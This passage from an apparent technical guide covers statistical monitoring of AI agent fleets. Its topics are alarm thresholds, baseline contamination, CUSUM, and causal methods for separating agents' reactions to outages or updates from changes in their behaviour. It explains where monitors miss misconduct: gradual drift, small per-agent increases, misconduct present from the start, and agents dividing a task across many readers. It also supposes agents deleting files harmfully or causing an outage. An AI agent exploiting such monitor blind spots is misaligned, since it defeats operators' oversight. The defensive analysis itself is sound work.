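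False alarms also tend to cluster, so the daily average doesn't show how many agents they affect. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector that checks each of an agent's calls for leaks. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per call, independent false alarms would affect about 69% of runs. The actual figure was 59%, because alarms were concentrated in the same runs. An operator who stops an agent at its first alarm should therefore set the threshold for whole runs rather than single calls. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk this way, as the chance that a harmless sequence triggers an alarm at any step.

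The figure of 324 is also optimistic because agent data are rarely normally distributed. Many measures are counts of uncommon events. In the ordinary week of the earlier example, agents averaged 0.05 denied requests an hour. Under a Poisson distribution the standard deviation is 0.22, so the three-sigma threshold is 0.72. A single denial in an hour exceeds it, so the 100 agents in that example would set off about 117 alarms a day through ordinary work.

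Other measures have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *On the Runtime-Efficacy Trade-off of Anomaly Detection Techniques for Real-Time Streaming Data* (2017) describes the t-distribution as a common substitute for the normal one in such cases. If all 20 measures followed a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails, the 240,000 tests would produce about 1,660 false alarms a day instead of 324. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations would reduce false alarms to one every two weeks for normal data, but only to about 390 a day for the heavy-tailed data.

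Bridges and colleagues found a similar excess in real traffic from an office of about 50 researchers. The existing detector they analysed assumed a normal distribution, and it produced more than 60 alerts at a threshold that should have produced two. Heavy tails may not be the only reason. The detector's designers had set aside the most extreme 15% of observations before fitting the distribution, which made normal behaviour look less varied than it was.

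Short baselines cause even more false alarms because the average and standard deviation are estimated from less data. Helm and colleagues give a formula for the resulting false alarm rate. With only ten baseline hours, the rate for high values is about 0.9% instead of 0.135%, which would turn the 324 false alarms into more than 2,000.

### Thresholds that allow for many tests

The simplest fix is to set the threshold by how many alerts analysts can handle. If a system produces N scores a minute and analysts can handle M alerts a minute, the operator raises an alarm only when a value has a probability below M/N under the baseline. Bridges and colleagues allowed one alert a minute, which gave a cut-off of about 0.0002 for their simulated traffic and produced 0.64 alerts a minute. Compared with the 0.3% cut-off, this raised precision from 73% to 86% but reduced the share of attack records flagged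 from 7.6% to 0.4%. The attack was still easy to see because it began with a burst of activity that set off many alerts at once.

False-discovery control limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the number of false alarms. For each test, the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. In the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share below 10% in 240,000 tests, the analyst finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.1/240,000, and raises alarms for the i tests with the smallest p-values. If 50 tests qualify, the cut-off is about 0.00002, equivalent to 4.1 standard deviations in normal data. The operator will miss some real but weaker anomalies, and has to wait until a batch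 of tests is complete. The p-values must also be accurate far into the tail, where the normal distribution fits worst.

Extreme-value theory addresses the tail directly. After a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch needed to know how high to build dikes so that waves would almost never exceed them. The record contained few waves that high, if any. Statisticians developed a method that ignores ordinary values and fits a curve to the highest ones. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, adapted it to streams of data. Their threshold is

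z = t + (σ/γ) × [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1],

where q is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, n is the number of baseline values, and N is how many of them exceed a high starting level t. The scale σ and the heaviness of the tail γ come from how far those N values exceed t.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 baseline hours have more than 15 deletions, σ is 2, and the operator accepts one false alarm in 10,000 hours. If the tail falls off as quickly as a normal distribution's (γ close to 0), the threshold is about 26. With a heavier tail (γ = 0.2), it is about 34. The method needs around 1,000 values for calibration, which for hourly data means six weeks without a change of model. It also assumes that the distribution stays the same. Siffer and colleagues offer a version for drifting data that subtracts a recent local average, but it has the weaknesses of a rolling baseline, described below.

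Conformal methods don't assume any particular distribution. They rank a new value among the baseline values, so a value higher than all 999 hourly baseline values has a p-value of 1/1,000. The p-value is valid if the values are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Small p-values require a lot of baseline data. Reaching the cut-off of 0.00002 from the false-discovery example would take about 48,000 baseline hours from one agent, or five and a half years. Pooling data from several agents shortens the wait, but it works only if the agents are similar.

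Newer versions accumulate evidence over time. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) discusses methods that work like a gambler who bets each hour that something has changed, with an alarm raised if the initial stake multiplies by 1,000. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 1,000. Tracking 20 measures for each of 500 agents takes 10,000 such gamblers, so the operator should expect at most ten false alarms over the system's life. But a gambler who has lost most of the stake during a long normal period will be slow to notice a later change. Versions that restart the betting react faster but give a weaker guarantee, which limits only the average rate of false alarms.

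Agent logs often violate exchangeability, the assumption that the order of observations doesn't matter, because an agent that has just started a clean-up job will delete many files for several hours in a row. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing instead whether behaviour has changed given what came before. This test is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but it requires a model of how each hour's activity normally depends on the previous hour's.

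### When the baseline already contains misconduct

In the first example, clean hours averaged 10 deletions with a standard deviation of 2, so the threshold was 16. If the agent had already been misbehaving in a tenth of the baseline hours, with 40 deletions in each, the average would be 13 and the standard deviation 9.2. The threshold would then be about 41, and another hour with 40 deletions would not trigger an alarm.

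More extreme misconduct would be no easier to detect. If the bad hours had 4,000 deletions each, the threshold would rise to just over 4,000. Under the three-sigma rule, misconduct that fills a tenth of the baseline hours at a constant level can never set off an alarm at that level, because the standard deviation rises in proportion to the size of the misconduct. Statisticians call this masking. If only a twentieth of the hours were contaminated, at the original deletion counts, the threshold would be 32 and the alarm would work.

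Robust statistics are the usual remedy. Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017) found that data from Twitter's servers were rarely normally distributed. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* describes the two detectors they developed for these servers. Both first remove the daily cycle and the trend. One then replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data, apart from any anomalies, are normally distributed.

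For seven hours with 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 40 deletions, the median is 10. The sorted distances from the median are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 30, so the MAD is 1. The robust threshold is 10 + 3 × 1.4826 × 1, or about 14.4, while the ordinary three-sigma threshold is 48.5. In the larger example with a tenth of the hours contaminated, the robust threshold would be about 17, close to the correct 16.

The median and MAD tolerate contamination of up to half the data, although the threshold becomes less accurate well before that. Hochenbaum and colleagues note that their robust detector needs more computation. A more serious problem for agent logs is that many measures are zero in most hours, so the median and MAD are both zero and any activity sets off an alarm. Robust thresholds can also flag normal behaviour that occurs in only a minority of hours. If scheduled clean-up jobs caused the hours with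 40 deletions, the threshold of 17 would flag each of those hours.

Sometimes the entire baseline already contains the problem. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied conversations in which a language model's performance declines as the history grows. The decline began at the first turn, so an analyst had no earlier period to use as a reference.

### Baselines that follow the drift

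Deletions that grow by 2% a day double in 35 days and reach eight times their original level in 105. If the operator uses the previous seven days as a rolling baseline, the baseline grows too, and each day's count is only about 8% above it. With a standard deviation of 20% of the average, a threshold of three standard deviations is 60% above the baseline, so the growth never sets off an alarm. Every rolling baseline shifts in this way, so gradual changes come to be treated as normal.

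A frozen baseline, which keeps the original level as its reference, would raise the alarm after about 24 days, whether the growth came from misconduct or from a growing workload. Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that answered 50 questions. The correct answers to ten questions kept changing, and the agents learned the new ones from each other. A frozen baseline repeatedly flagged this legitimate learning. A rolling baseline of 200 steps mostly did not, but it also missed harmful change that was gradual enough. A rolling baseline can detect even a sudden, permanent shift only until its window has filled with data from after the shift.

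Researchers have conjectured that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every harmful drift. Their proof covers only rolling and frozen baselines, under simplifying assumptions that their simulation did not fully meet. Still, the basic problem seems hard to avoid, because a monitor that measures only how behaviour changes has no information about whether the change is acceptable.

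Operators can run both baselines, using the rolling one to detect sudden changes and the frozen one to detect slow ones. They can also set an alarm on the gap between the two. If activity grows by 2% a day, a seven-day average will rise to 50% above the frozen level in the fourth week. This mostly takes staff time, since someone has to investigate the alarms that legitimate changes cause and decide when to approve a new reference. That person also has to check the reference for contamination, which freezing would make permanent.

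A monitor usually needs a new baseline when the model changes. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of one model, then applied it to a model from another family doing the same tasks with the same tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs and was barely better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time.

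### Small changes that add up

Misconduct can also stay below a threshold without any drift in the baseline. If an agent deletes an average of 10 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 2, an increase to 12 is only one standard deviation above average, but it adds 1,440 deletions over 30 days. Security analysts call such behaviour "low and slow". In *From Noise to Signal*, a statistical detector tested on 75 login scenarios missed 74.5% of the anomalous ones and caught only 3 of 20 borderline cases. The test was small, but its result is consistent with the file-deletion example, because each event in such a scenario may be ordinary by itself.

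CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, addresses this by adding up small departures. E. S. Page of Cambridge University published it in 1954. The analyst first converts each value into z, its distance from the baseline average in standard deviations, and then updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

Subtracting the allowance k every hour keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the total S never falls below zero. An alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. For the agent with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

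| Hour | Deletions | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 13 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 12 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 14 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The CUSUM alarm goes off in hour 8, although no hour comes near the three-sigma threshold of 16. With these settings and normally distributed data, CUSUM takes about 10 hours on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, while the three-sigma rule takes about 44. CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, one every 930 hours compared with one every 741.

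The floor at zero prevents earlier low values from offsetting a later rise. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) gives 35 hourly measurements with a target of 12, where the last five range from 13.5 to 15.5. A Shewhart chart signals a shift only in hour 35. An older form of CUSUM without the floor gives no alarm, because values slightly below 12 had built up a negative total over the previous day. With the floor and Maghsoodloo's settings, the formula above gives an alarm in hour 33.

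CUSUM has to be set for a particular size of change. The best allowance is half the shift the analyst wants to detect, as Bourazas explains in *Statistical Process Control* (2026), and a small allowance makes the chart slower to react to large shifts. CUSUM also needs a very accurate baseline. If the agent's true average is 11 deletions instead of 10, it will raise a false alarm about every 38 hours instead of every 930. Like a frozen baseline, CUSUM will eventually flag any lasting change, including a legitimate one.

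Alarm settings tuned on one language model can work poorly on others. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tuned a CUSUM rule on one model and applied it unchanged to two others, where it caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on the first and 1 of 18 on the second. A plain threshold on a different measure caught 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 stable conversations.

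CUSUM also needs several steps to accumulate evidence, and an agent's run may end before then. Dubey compared a monitor that accumulates evidence with one that scores each step separately. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps followed the start of a failure, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did. In one outside collection of failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and the accumulating monitor caught about 5% of the failures.

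### Changes that the measure does not show

Thresholds on single agents can miss a collective anomaly. If 500 agents each go from 10 deletions an hour to 12, none reaches an alarm threshold of 16, but the group deletes 1,000 more files every hour. The operator can catch this by applying a threshold to the total. If the agents vary independently, the baseline total averages 5,000 an hour with a standard deviation of about 45, so the increase is about 22 standard deviations.

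However, agents that share servers and instructions do not vary independently. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is about 450, so the same increase of 1,000 is only 2.2 standard deviations and a three-sigma threshold would miss it. A threshold on the total would also miss agents that divide up a job without doing more work than usual, such as the thirty agents that each read one page of a confidential file. To catch them, an analyst would have to think of counting how many different pages of the same file the group has read.

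Averages can also stay flat while the behaviour behind them gets worse. Suppose agents delete 40 files an hour in both the baseline and the incident window, but the unrecoverable share rises from 1% to 25%, which is an increase from 0.4 files an hour to 10. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but begins to do so for different reasons. The paper proposes monitoring the agent's stated reasoning as well as its decisions, but acknowledges that stable stated reasoning does not prove that the underlying reasoning is unchanged.

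Counting events by severity is a more direct fix, but someone must decide in advance which actions are serious. It also adds measures, which brings back the problem of many tests. Serious events are rare, so their baseline will often be zero. For an action that should never happen, a fixed rule that reports every occurrence is probably better than any statistical threshold.

### What no threshold can repair

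Moving an alarm threshold trades missed misconduct against false alarms but doesn't make misconduct easier to distinguish from normal behaviour. If a clean-up job and a harmful deletion spree both produce 40 deletions an hour, any threshold on that count will flag both or neither.

A better threshold also cannot make up for missing log entries or the lack of a normal period. If agents have misbehaved in the same way since their first day, robust statistics will treat the misconduct as normal because it makes up most of the data, a frozen baseline will include it, and CUSUM will have no deviations to add up.

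A threshold also can't show what caused a change. If hundreds of agents retry failed requests during an outage, the alarm will correctly detect a statistical change even if every agent is doing what its operator wants.

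## Telling a reaction to outside events from a change in the agents

An investigator who finds a sudden rise in logged activity has to work out how much of it is a reaction to outside events, such as retries during an outage. Outside events are those that come from anyone or anything other than the agents under investigation, including a supplier, the operator, the public or another group of agents.

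### Events that agents react to

A reaction can look like misconduct, and it can also hide misconduct.

| Event | How the reaction can look like misconduct | How it can hide misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Repeated requests look like an attack on a server | A few harmful requests get lost among thousands of retries |
| New batch of tasks | Agents open files they have never used before | An easy batch lowers the number of denied requests |
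| Model or prompt update | Many agents change at the same hour, as if by agreement | Analysts blame the update for every change they find |
| News | Many agents visit the same site at once | An improper search looks topical |
| Human intervention | Agents repost what a moderator deleted | A new limit lowers activity, though the agents would behave the same without it |
| Message from another agent | Several agents suddenly do the same unusual thing | The agent that started it has only one short message in its log |

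Errors are common even on ordinary days. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of calls to language models returned errors. A failed attempt stays in the text that the agent's model reads at each later step and can make the next attempt more likely to fail. An agent's behaviour may therefore remain unusual after the service has recovered.

Retries can also make an outage worse. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes many agents losing their model provider and all retrying at the same fixed interval, such as one second. Each wave of requests uses up the provider's rate limit again and prevents recovery. The paper's simulation has 100 simultaneous requests to a provider that accepts 15 a minute. Even if each request were sent only once, the provider would need almost seven minutes to serve them all. In the provider's logs, these retries would look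 much like a deliberate attempt to overload it.

Agents also react to each other. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, and hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies.

### Order and delay

The simplest check is to join the agents' logs to a dated record of outside events, such as the provider's outage reports, the operator's update history, the task queue and any moderation decisions. The analyst then checks whether the behaviour changed after the event and with a plausible delay. If agents retry after one second, retries should begin within seconds of the first error, so a rise in retries that began 20 minutes before the error needs another explanation. This check requires accurate clocks, because if two systems' clocks differ by five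 minutes, a reaction can appear in the logs before its cause.

Moltbook is a useful test case because its agents regularly download their instructions from the platform. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) used 41 archived copies of the instruction files to date six changes and compared activity before and after each one. After a change on February 25, 2026, posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Without the instruction files, an analyst might have taken this for a coordinated spam campaign.

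The timing suggests that the new instructions caused the surge, but it doesn't show which instruction did. The platform introduced a puzzle that agents had to solve before their posts became visible, and on the same day it relaxed its rules on following other agents. Another change limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Comments across the platform had also spiked in the week before this change, reaching 2.2 million on one day, so the limit may not explain the whole drop.

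A real effect can also be invisible in the totals. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no effect from an earlier limit on comments, and they think a rush of new agents hid it. They could date the last of the six changes only to about March 1, because the archive first captured the new version on March 5. That uncertainty makes it hard to be sure that a change in behaviour came after the change in instructions.

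The choice of time window can reverse the order in which accounts appear to react to an event. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) studied how accounts returned after a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook. It treated regular posting times as a sign that an agent was running on a schedule, and irregular times as a sign that a human was prompting it. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, so the paper concludes that human-prompted accounts returned first. Elsewhere, it reports that the share of regular accounts rose to 47.9% from February 3 to 6, and concludes that scheduled agents returned first. The longer window includes February 5, when Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. That change could have affected how regularly agents posted, regardless of which accounts returned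 first.

### Trends that were already under way

A change that follows an event may be part of an older trend. Interrupted time series analysis estimates the trend before the event, extends it past the event and measures how far later behaviour departs from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain how researchers use this method for health measures that began at a clearly defined time. The equation is

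Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ,

where Yₜ is the measure at time T, T₀ is the time of the event, and Xₜ is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the slope before the event, β₂ is the jump at the event, and β₃ is the change in slope. Subtracting T₀ in the last term ensures that β₂ measures the jump at the event. Otherwise it would measure the gap between the old and new trend lines at time zero, which could be weeks earlier. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published this version as a correction, because their original equation could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients.

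Suppose agents make 20 calls an hour at the start of a month, and the number grows by half a call each day. On day 20 the operator updates the model. Calls jump from 30 to 45 an hour, then keep growing at the old pace. The average is 25 calls an hour for the 20 days before the update and 50 for the 20 days after it. Someone who compared only the averages would attribute 25 extra calls an hour to the update, but the jump is only 15, and the other 10 come from the trend.

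Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend stating the expected form of the effect before the analysis. For example, an outage should cause a jump that fades, while a model update may cause a permanent one. Neighbouring hours tend to resemble each other, and *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* notes that the analysis usually needs to adjust for this. Without the adjustment, the result will normally look more certain than it is.

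The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. It could not separate the effects of Moltbook's two changes on February 25, because both would contribute to the same jump. To separate the effects of simultaneous events, an analyst needs agents that experienced one event but not the other.

### Agents that the event did not reach

Suppose a file store fails at noon, and that afternoon a customer complains about a surge in calls to its database. Forty agents had kept their working files in the store. Each has gone from 20 database calls an hour to 80, perhaps to retrieve records it has lost. Forty other agents use the same model and do similar work but keep their files elsewhere. Each of these has gone from 20 calls an hour to 30.

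Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed group:

(80 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 50.

The 10 extra calls by each peer reflect whatever affected everyone that afternoon, such as a busier batch of tasks. The remaining 50 calls an hour are due to something specific to the exposed agents. The outage is the obvious candidate, but if the operator also gave those forty agents new instructions at noon, the calculation can't separate their effects.

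The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the outage, the exposed agents' calls would also have risen by 10. An analyst can't observe this, but can check whether the two groups rose and fell together on earlier days. The assumption is stronger if the groups start at different levels. If the exposed agents had started at 40 calls an hour, an equal increase would take them to 50, while an equal percentage increase (50%) would take them to 60. The analyst should choose which kind of increase to assume before seeing the result.

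Software engineers use the same design to compare servers that run old and new versions of a program at the same time. *RANalyzer* (2026) warns that this comparison can fail in wireless networks, because reception may change for one group and not the other, and the analysis would wrongly attribute the difference to the software. A change in task difficulty that affects only one group of agents could cause the same error.

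Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, point out other weaknesses of the standard design. Analyses that use it often treat observations as independent although they follow one another in time, which makes the result look too precise. Most also compare only one point before the event with one after, so they don't show when the effect started or how fast it faded. Knowing both helps an investigator distinguish a reaction to an outage from a lasting change in the agents.

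### Building a comparison group

When no single group of peers resembles the exposed agents closely enough, a synthetic control combines several groups, weighted so that the combination matches the exposed agents' history. Suppose group A usually makes 15 calls an hour and group B makes 27.5. For weeks, 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B has closely matched the exposed agents' rate of about 20 calls an hour. On the afternoon of the outage, A makes 25 calls an hour and B makes 40. The expected rate for the exposed agents is therefore 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 40 = 31, so 49 of their 80 calls an hour remain unexplained.

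A synthetic control is reliable only if it closely matches the real series before the event. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) measures this match by how closely the two series move together and by the average gap between them. It also limits how many groups receive weight, because a combination of too many can match the past by chance. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) recommends leaving out groups that experienced similar events, checking whether the result holds without the most heavily weighted groups, and testing placebo windows.

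The analyst can also use the comparison groups as placebos by pretending that the event happened to each of them in turn. According to *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, most published studies have only a few dozen comparison units, which limits the strength of the evidence just as having few placebo windows does.

Brodersen and colleagues combine a synthetic control with a model of the exposed group's own history. In simplified form, their model is

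yₜ = μₜ + sₜ + β₁x₁ₜ + … + β_J x_Jₜ + εₜ,

where yₜ is the exposed group's activity, μₜ is a level that can drift, sₜ is a repeating daily or weekly pattern, the x terms are the activity of J comparison groups, and εₜ is noise. The analyst fits the model to data from before the event. The comparison groups' later activity then gives a prediction of what the exposed group would have done without the event. Subtracting the prediction from the actual activity gives an estimated effect for every hour, with a range of uncertainty that widens over time. The method is Bayesian, so instead of committing to one set of comparison groups, it averages over many possible sets according to how well they fit.

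The researchers tested the model on an advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 regions of the United States. The 95 were chosen at random, so the model's estimate could be compared with the result of a proper experiment. The model estimated 88,400 extra clicks, and the experiment 84,700. When the researchers replaced the comparison regions with data on how often people searched for related products, the model's estimate was 85,900. They also applied the model to the regions without advertisements and, as expected, found no significant effect.

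This is encouraging, but agents are probably harder to model. In simulations, the model usually detected a 25% effect but missed a 1% effect about 90% of the time. It was also much less accurate when the relationship between the series became less stable partway through. With agents, the relationship between two groups can change whenever either group gets a new kind of task.

### Measures that the event should not change

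A negative control is a comparison that the suspected cause could not have affected. In the example, the outage should not change how often agents use a translation tool, but a busier batch of tasks might. If translation requests rose equally in both groups, the batch probably affected both alike. If they tripled only among the exposed agents, those agents probably received different work, and the outage may not explain all 50 extra calls.

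Bots and colleagues recommend listing the possible confounds before choosing a control and stating in advance which way each would bias the result. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that a reassuring result may come from two biases that cancel out. A worrying result may have a harmless cause, such as an error in how the log counts translation requests.

### Outside triggers and chain reactions

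The methods so far estimate the total effect of an event. They don't distinguish agents that respond to the event from agents that respond to each other. For example, an agent that receives an error might post a message, and two agents that read it might run their own checks and post about the results.

A Hawkes process, or self-exciting process, is a mathematical model of such chains. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, write the expected rate of events at time t as

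λ(t) = μ(t) + n × Σ h(t − tᵢ).

The first term, μ(t), is the rate of outside triggers. The sum runs over all earlier events, and h describes how quickly responses follow each one. The branching ratio n is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers.

If n is below 1, a single outside trigger leads on average to n direct responses, n² responses to those, and so on. Including the trigger itself, the total is

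1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

This comes to 2 events at n = 0.5 and 10 at n = 0.9, where nine out of ten events are responses to earlier activity. If n stays above 1, activity tends to grow exponentially until something stops it.

The total number of events doesn't show whether the outside triggers or the agents have changed. If there are 100 outside triggers an hour and each event triggers 0.5 further events on average (n = 0.5), the total is 200 events an hour. That total could rise to 400 because outside triggers doubled, or because the agents became more responsive to each other and n rose to 0.75. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, explains that the delays between events can distinguish these causes. Outside triggers arrive regardless of what happened before, while responses tend to follow earlier events after a typical delay.

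The shape of a burst is another clue. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, examined daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had little activity or looked random. They sorted the bursts in the rest by the share of views that fell on the busiest day, then measured how fast views declined after the peak. The decline was roughly proportional to 1/tᵖ, where t is the time since the peak.

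| Kind of burst | Share of views on busiest day | Growth before peak | Typical p | Fall between day 1 and day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trigger, little sharing | Over 80% | Very little | 1.4 | 25-fold |
| Outside trigger, much sharing | 20–80% | Very little | 0.6 | 4-fold |
| Word of mouth | Under 20% | Substantial | 0.2 | 1.6-fold |

The three values of p fit a Hawkes model with a single parameter θ of about 0.4, which predicts values of 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ. However, the researchers sorted the videos by the share of views on the busiest day, and a burst with most of its views on one day must fade quickly, so this share and the speed of the decline partly measure the same thing. The growth before the peak is better evidence for the model because the researchers did not use it to sort the videos.

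These exponents reflect how long people take to respond, so they probably don't apply to agents that retry after one second or check in every 30 minutes. The growth before the peak may be more useful. An outage hits all the agents it affects at once, while behaviour that spreads through messages takes time to build up. But a gradual rise could also come from a task batch that the operator released in stages.

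### Mistaking a busy day for a chain reaction

A Hawkes model that treats the rate of outside triggers as constant will count a change in that rate as self-excitation. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events whose average rate changed from one period to the next. The true branching ratio was 0, but the estimate was close to 1. In another simulation, the branching ratio was 0.5 throughout and the rate of outside triggers differed by 40% between two periods. The estimate was 0.9, which implies ten events for each trigger instead of two.

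The error arises because events bunch together in the busy period, and a model that assumes outside causes produce events at a constant rate can account for the bunching only as events triggering one another. An operator that assigns many more tasks on some days than on others could therefore wrongly conclude that its agents are prompting each other to act.

Researchers studying financial markets have mistaken a reaction to outside news for self-excitation, in which trades trigger more trades. On September 18, 2007, the US Federal Reserve announced a lower interest rate than investors expected, and trading that afternoon rose far above its usual level. One group of researchers had adjusted for the average daily pattern of trading. According to Filimonov and Sornette, the group's method treated any departure from that average as self-excitation, so it misclassified much of the reaction to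 the announcement. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) describes the same error in earthquake research and recommends letting the rate of externally caused events vary in the model.

Batched timestamps cause a similar problem. When Filimonov and Sornette grouped independent events into one-second bundles and analysed them as if the times were accurate to the millisecond, they estimated n at about 0.86, although the true value was 0. Logging software that saves agents' actions in batches could inflate the estimate in the same way.

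A better approach is to fit the rival explanations to the data and compare the fits. Sornette simulated a fivefold surge in outside triggers. A method that considered only self-excitation wrongly reported a runaway chain, with n above 1, in 2.5% of cases. Including an outside surge as a possible explanation reduced this to 0.5%, but also reduced detection of real runaway chains from 78% to 71%. The result also depends on how long the analyst assumes an event keeps triggering responses. In a related test, assuming twice the true duration raised false alarms from 4% to 34%.

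Delayed responses can also make an intervention look effective when it wasn't. Sornette reanalysed the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea and found that new cases peaked on June 1, although people who fell ill from May 28 onwards infected very few others. The peak came from earlier infections, which took about two weeks to cause symptoms in the next person. A measure introduced in early June could have seemed to cause a decline that would have happened anyway. Similarly, if agents are still answering a queue of old messages, their activity may peak after its cause has ended, and whatever the operator does next will seem to have worked.

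### When agents affect the comparison group

Difference-in-differences and synthetic controls both assume that the event did not affect the comparison group. That assumption is often doubtful when agents share messages or storage. Statisticians call it interference when what happens to one unit affects the outcomes of others, as *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains.

In the example, suppose the exposed agents asked their peers to look up some of the lost records, and this accounts for 8 of each peer's 10 extra calls an hour. Without the outage, each peer's calls would have risen by only 2, so the outage added 58 calls an hour to each exposed agent instead of 50. If the exposed agents instead took over some of their peers' lookups, reducing each peer's calls by 5, each peer's calls would otherwise have risen by 15, and the outage would have added 45 calls an hour to each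 exposed agent.

*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) confirms that interference can bias the difference in either direction, although people usually expect the difference to shrink. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) reports that some researchers argue for one direction of bias and then treat their estimate as a minimum. An investigator could do the same, but only with evidence that the peers were drawn into the incident and did not hand over their work.

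Exposed units also affect each other, and *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) identifies this as another source of bias. The 80 calls an hour include each agent's reaction to its own lost files and its reaction to messages from the other 39. The comparison therefore can't show what one agent would have done alone. Experiments that rerun agents under changed conditions, described later, are better suited to that question.

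One remedy is to divide the peers by how much contact they have with the exposed agents, and use those without contact as the comparison group. If peers that share a message channel with the exposed agents rise from 20 to 30 calls an hour, and peers with no shared channel rise from 20 to 22, the estimated spillover is 8 calls an hour. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes how a broad definition of contact leaves few agents to compare with, while a narrow one leaves affected agents in the comparison group. Incomplete records of messages between agents make it harder to choose a definition.

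If every agent had some contact with the event, there is no uncontaminated comparison group. An analyst can instead compare the exposed group's behaviour with a forecast based on its own past, but this can't separate the event's effects from those of other events that happened at the same time.

### When the agents caused the event

Agents may cause an event that looks external. Suppose the file store failed because the forty agents had been copying far more files into it than their tasks required. An analyst who compares the afternoon only with earlier outages, when agents also made about 80 calls an hour, will find nothing unusual. The outage was part of the harm, so adjusting for it removes the incident from the analysis.

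Epidemiologists call this over-adjustment. *Consideration of overadjustment bias in guidelines and tools for systematic reviews* describes the common mistake of adjusting for something on the path from cause to effect, which usually makes the effect look smaller. *Not always towards the null* notes that over-adjustment can take other forms and does not always shrink the effect. One form is adjusting for a consequence of the outcome, which in the example might be the number of warnings the database sent because agents were making too many calls. The paper cites a review in which about 70% of studies of several risk factors had adjusted each factor for all the others, which can lead to this kind of error. An investigator who adjusts for every event in the record risks the same error.

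Before adjusting for an event, investigators should find out what caused it. If the agents' copying increased before noon, their behaviour may have caused the outage. The store's logs may show which requests overloaded it. OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an incident described later.

Some events have both kinds of cause. A provider may fail for reasons unrelated to the agents, and the agents' retries may then keep it from recovering. In that case, it's reasonable to treat the initial failure, but not the whole outage, as an outside event. If the cause remains unclear, investigators should report the result with and without the adjustment for the outside event.

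### Reactions that are still misconduct

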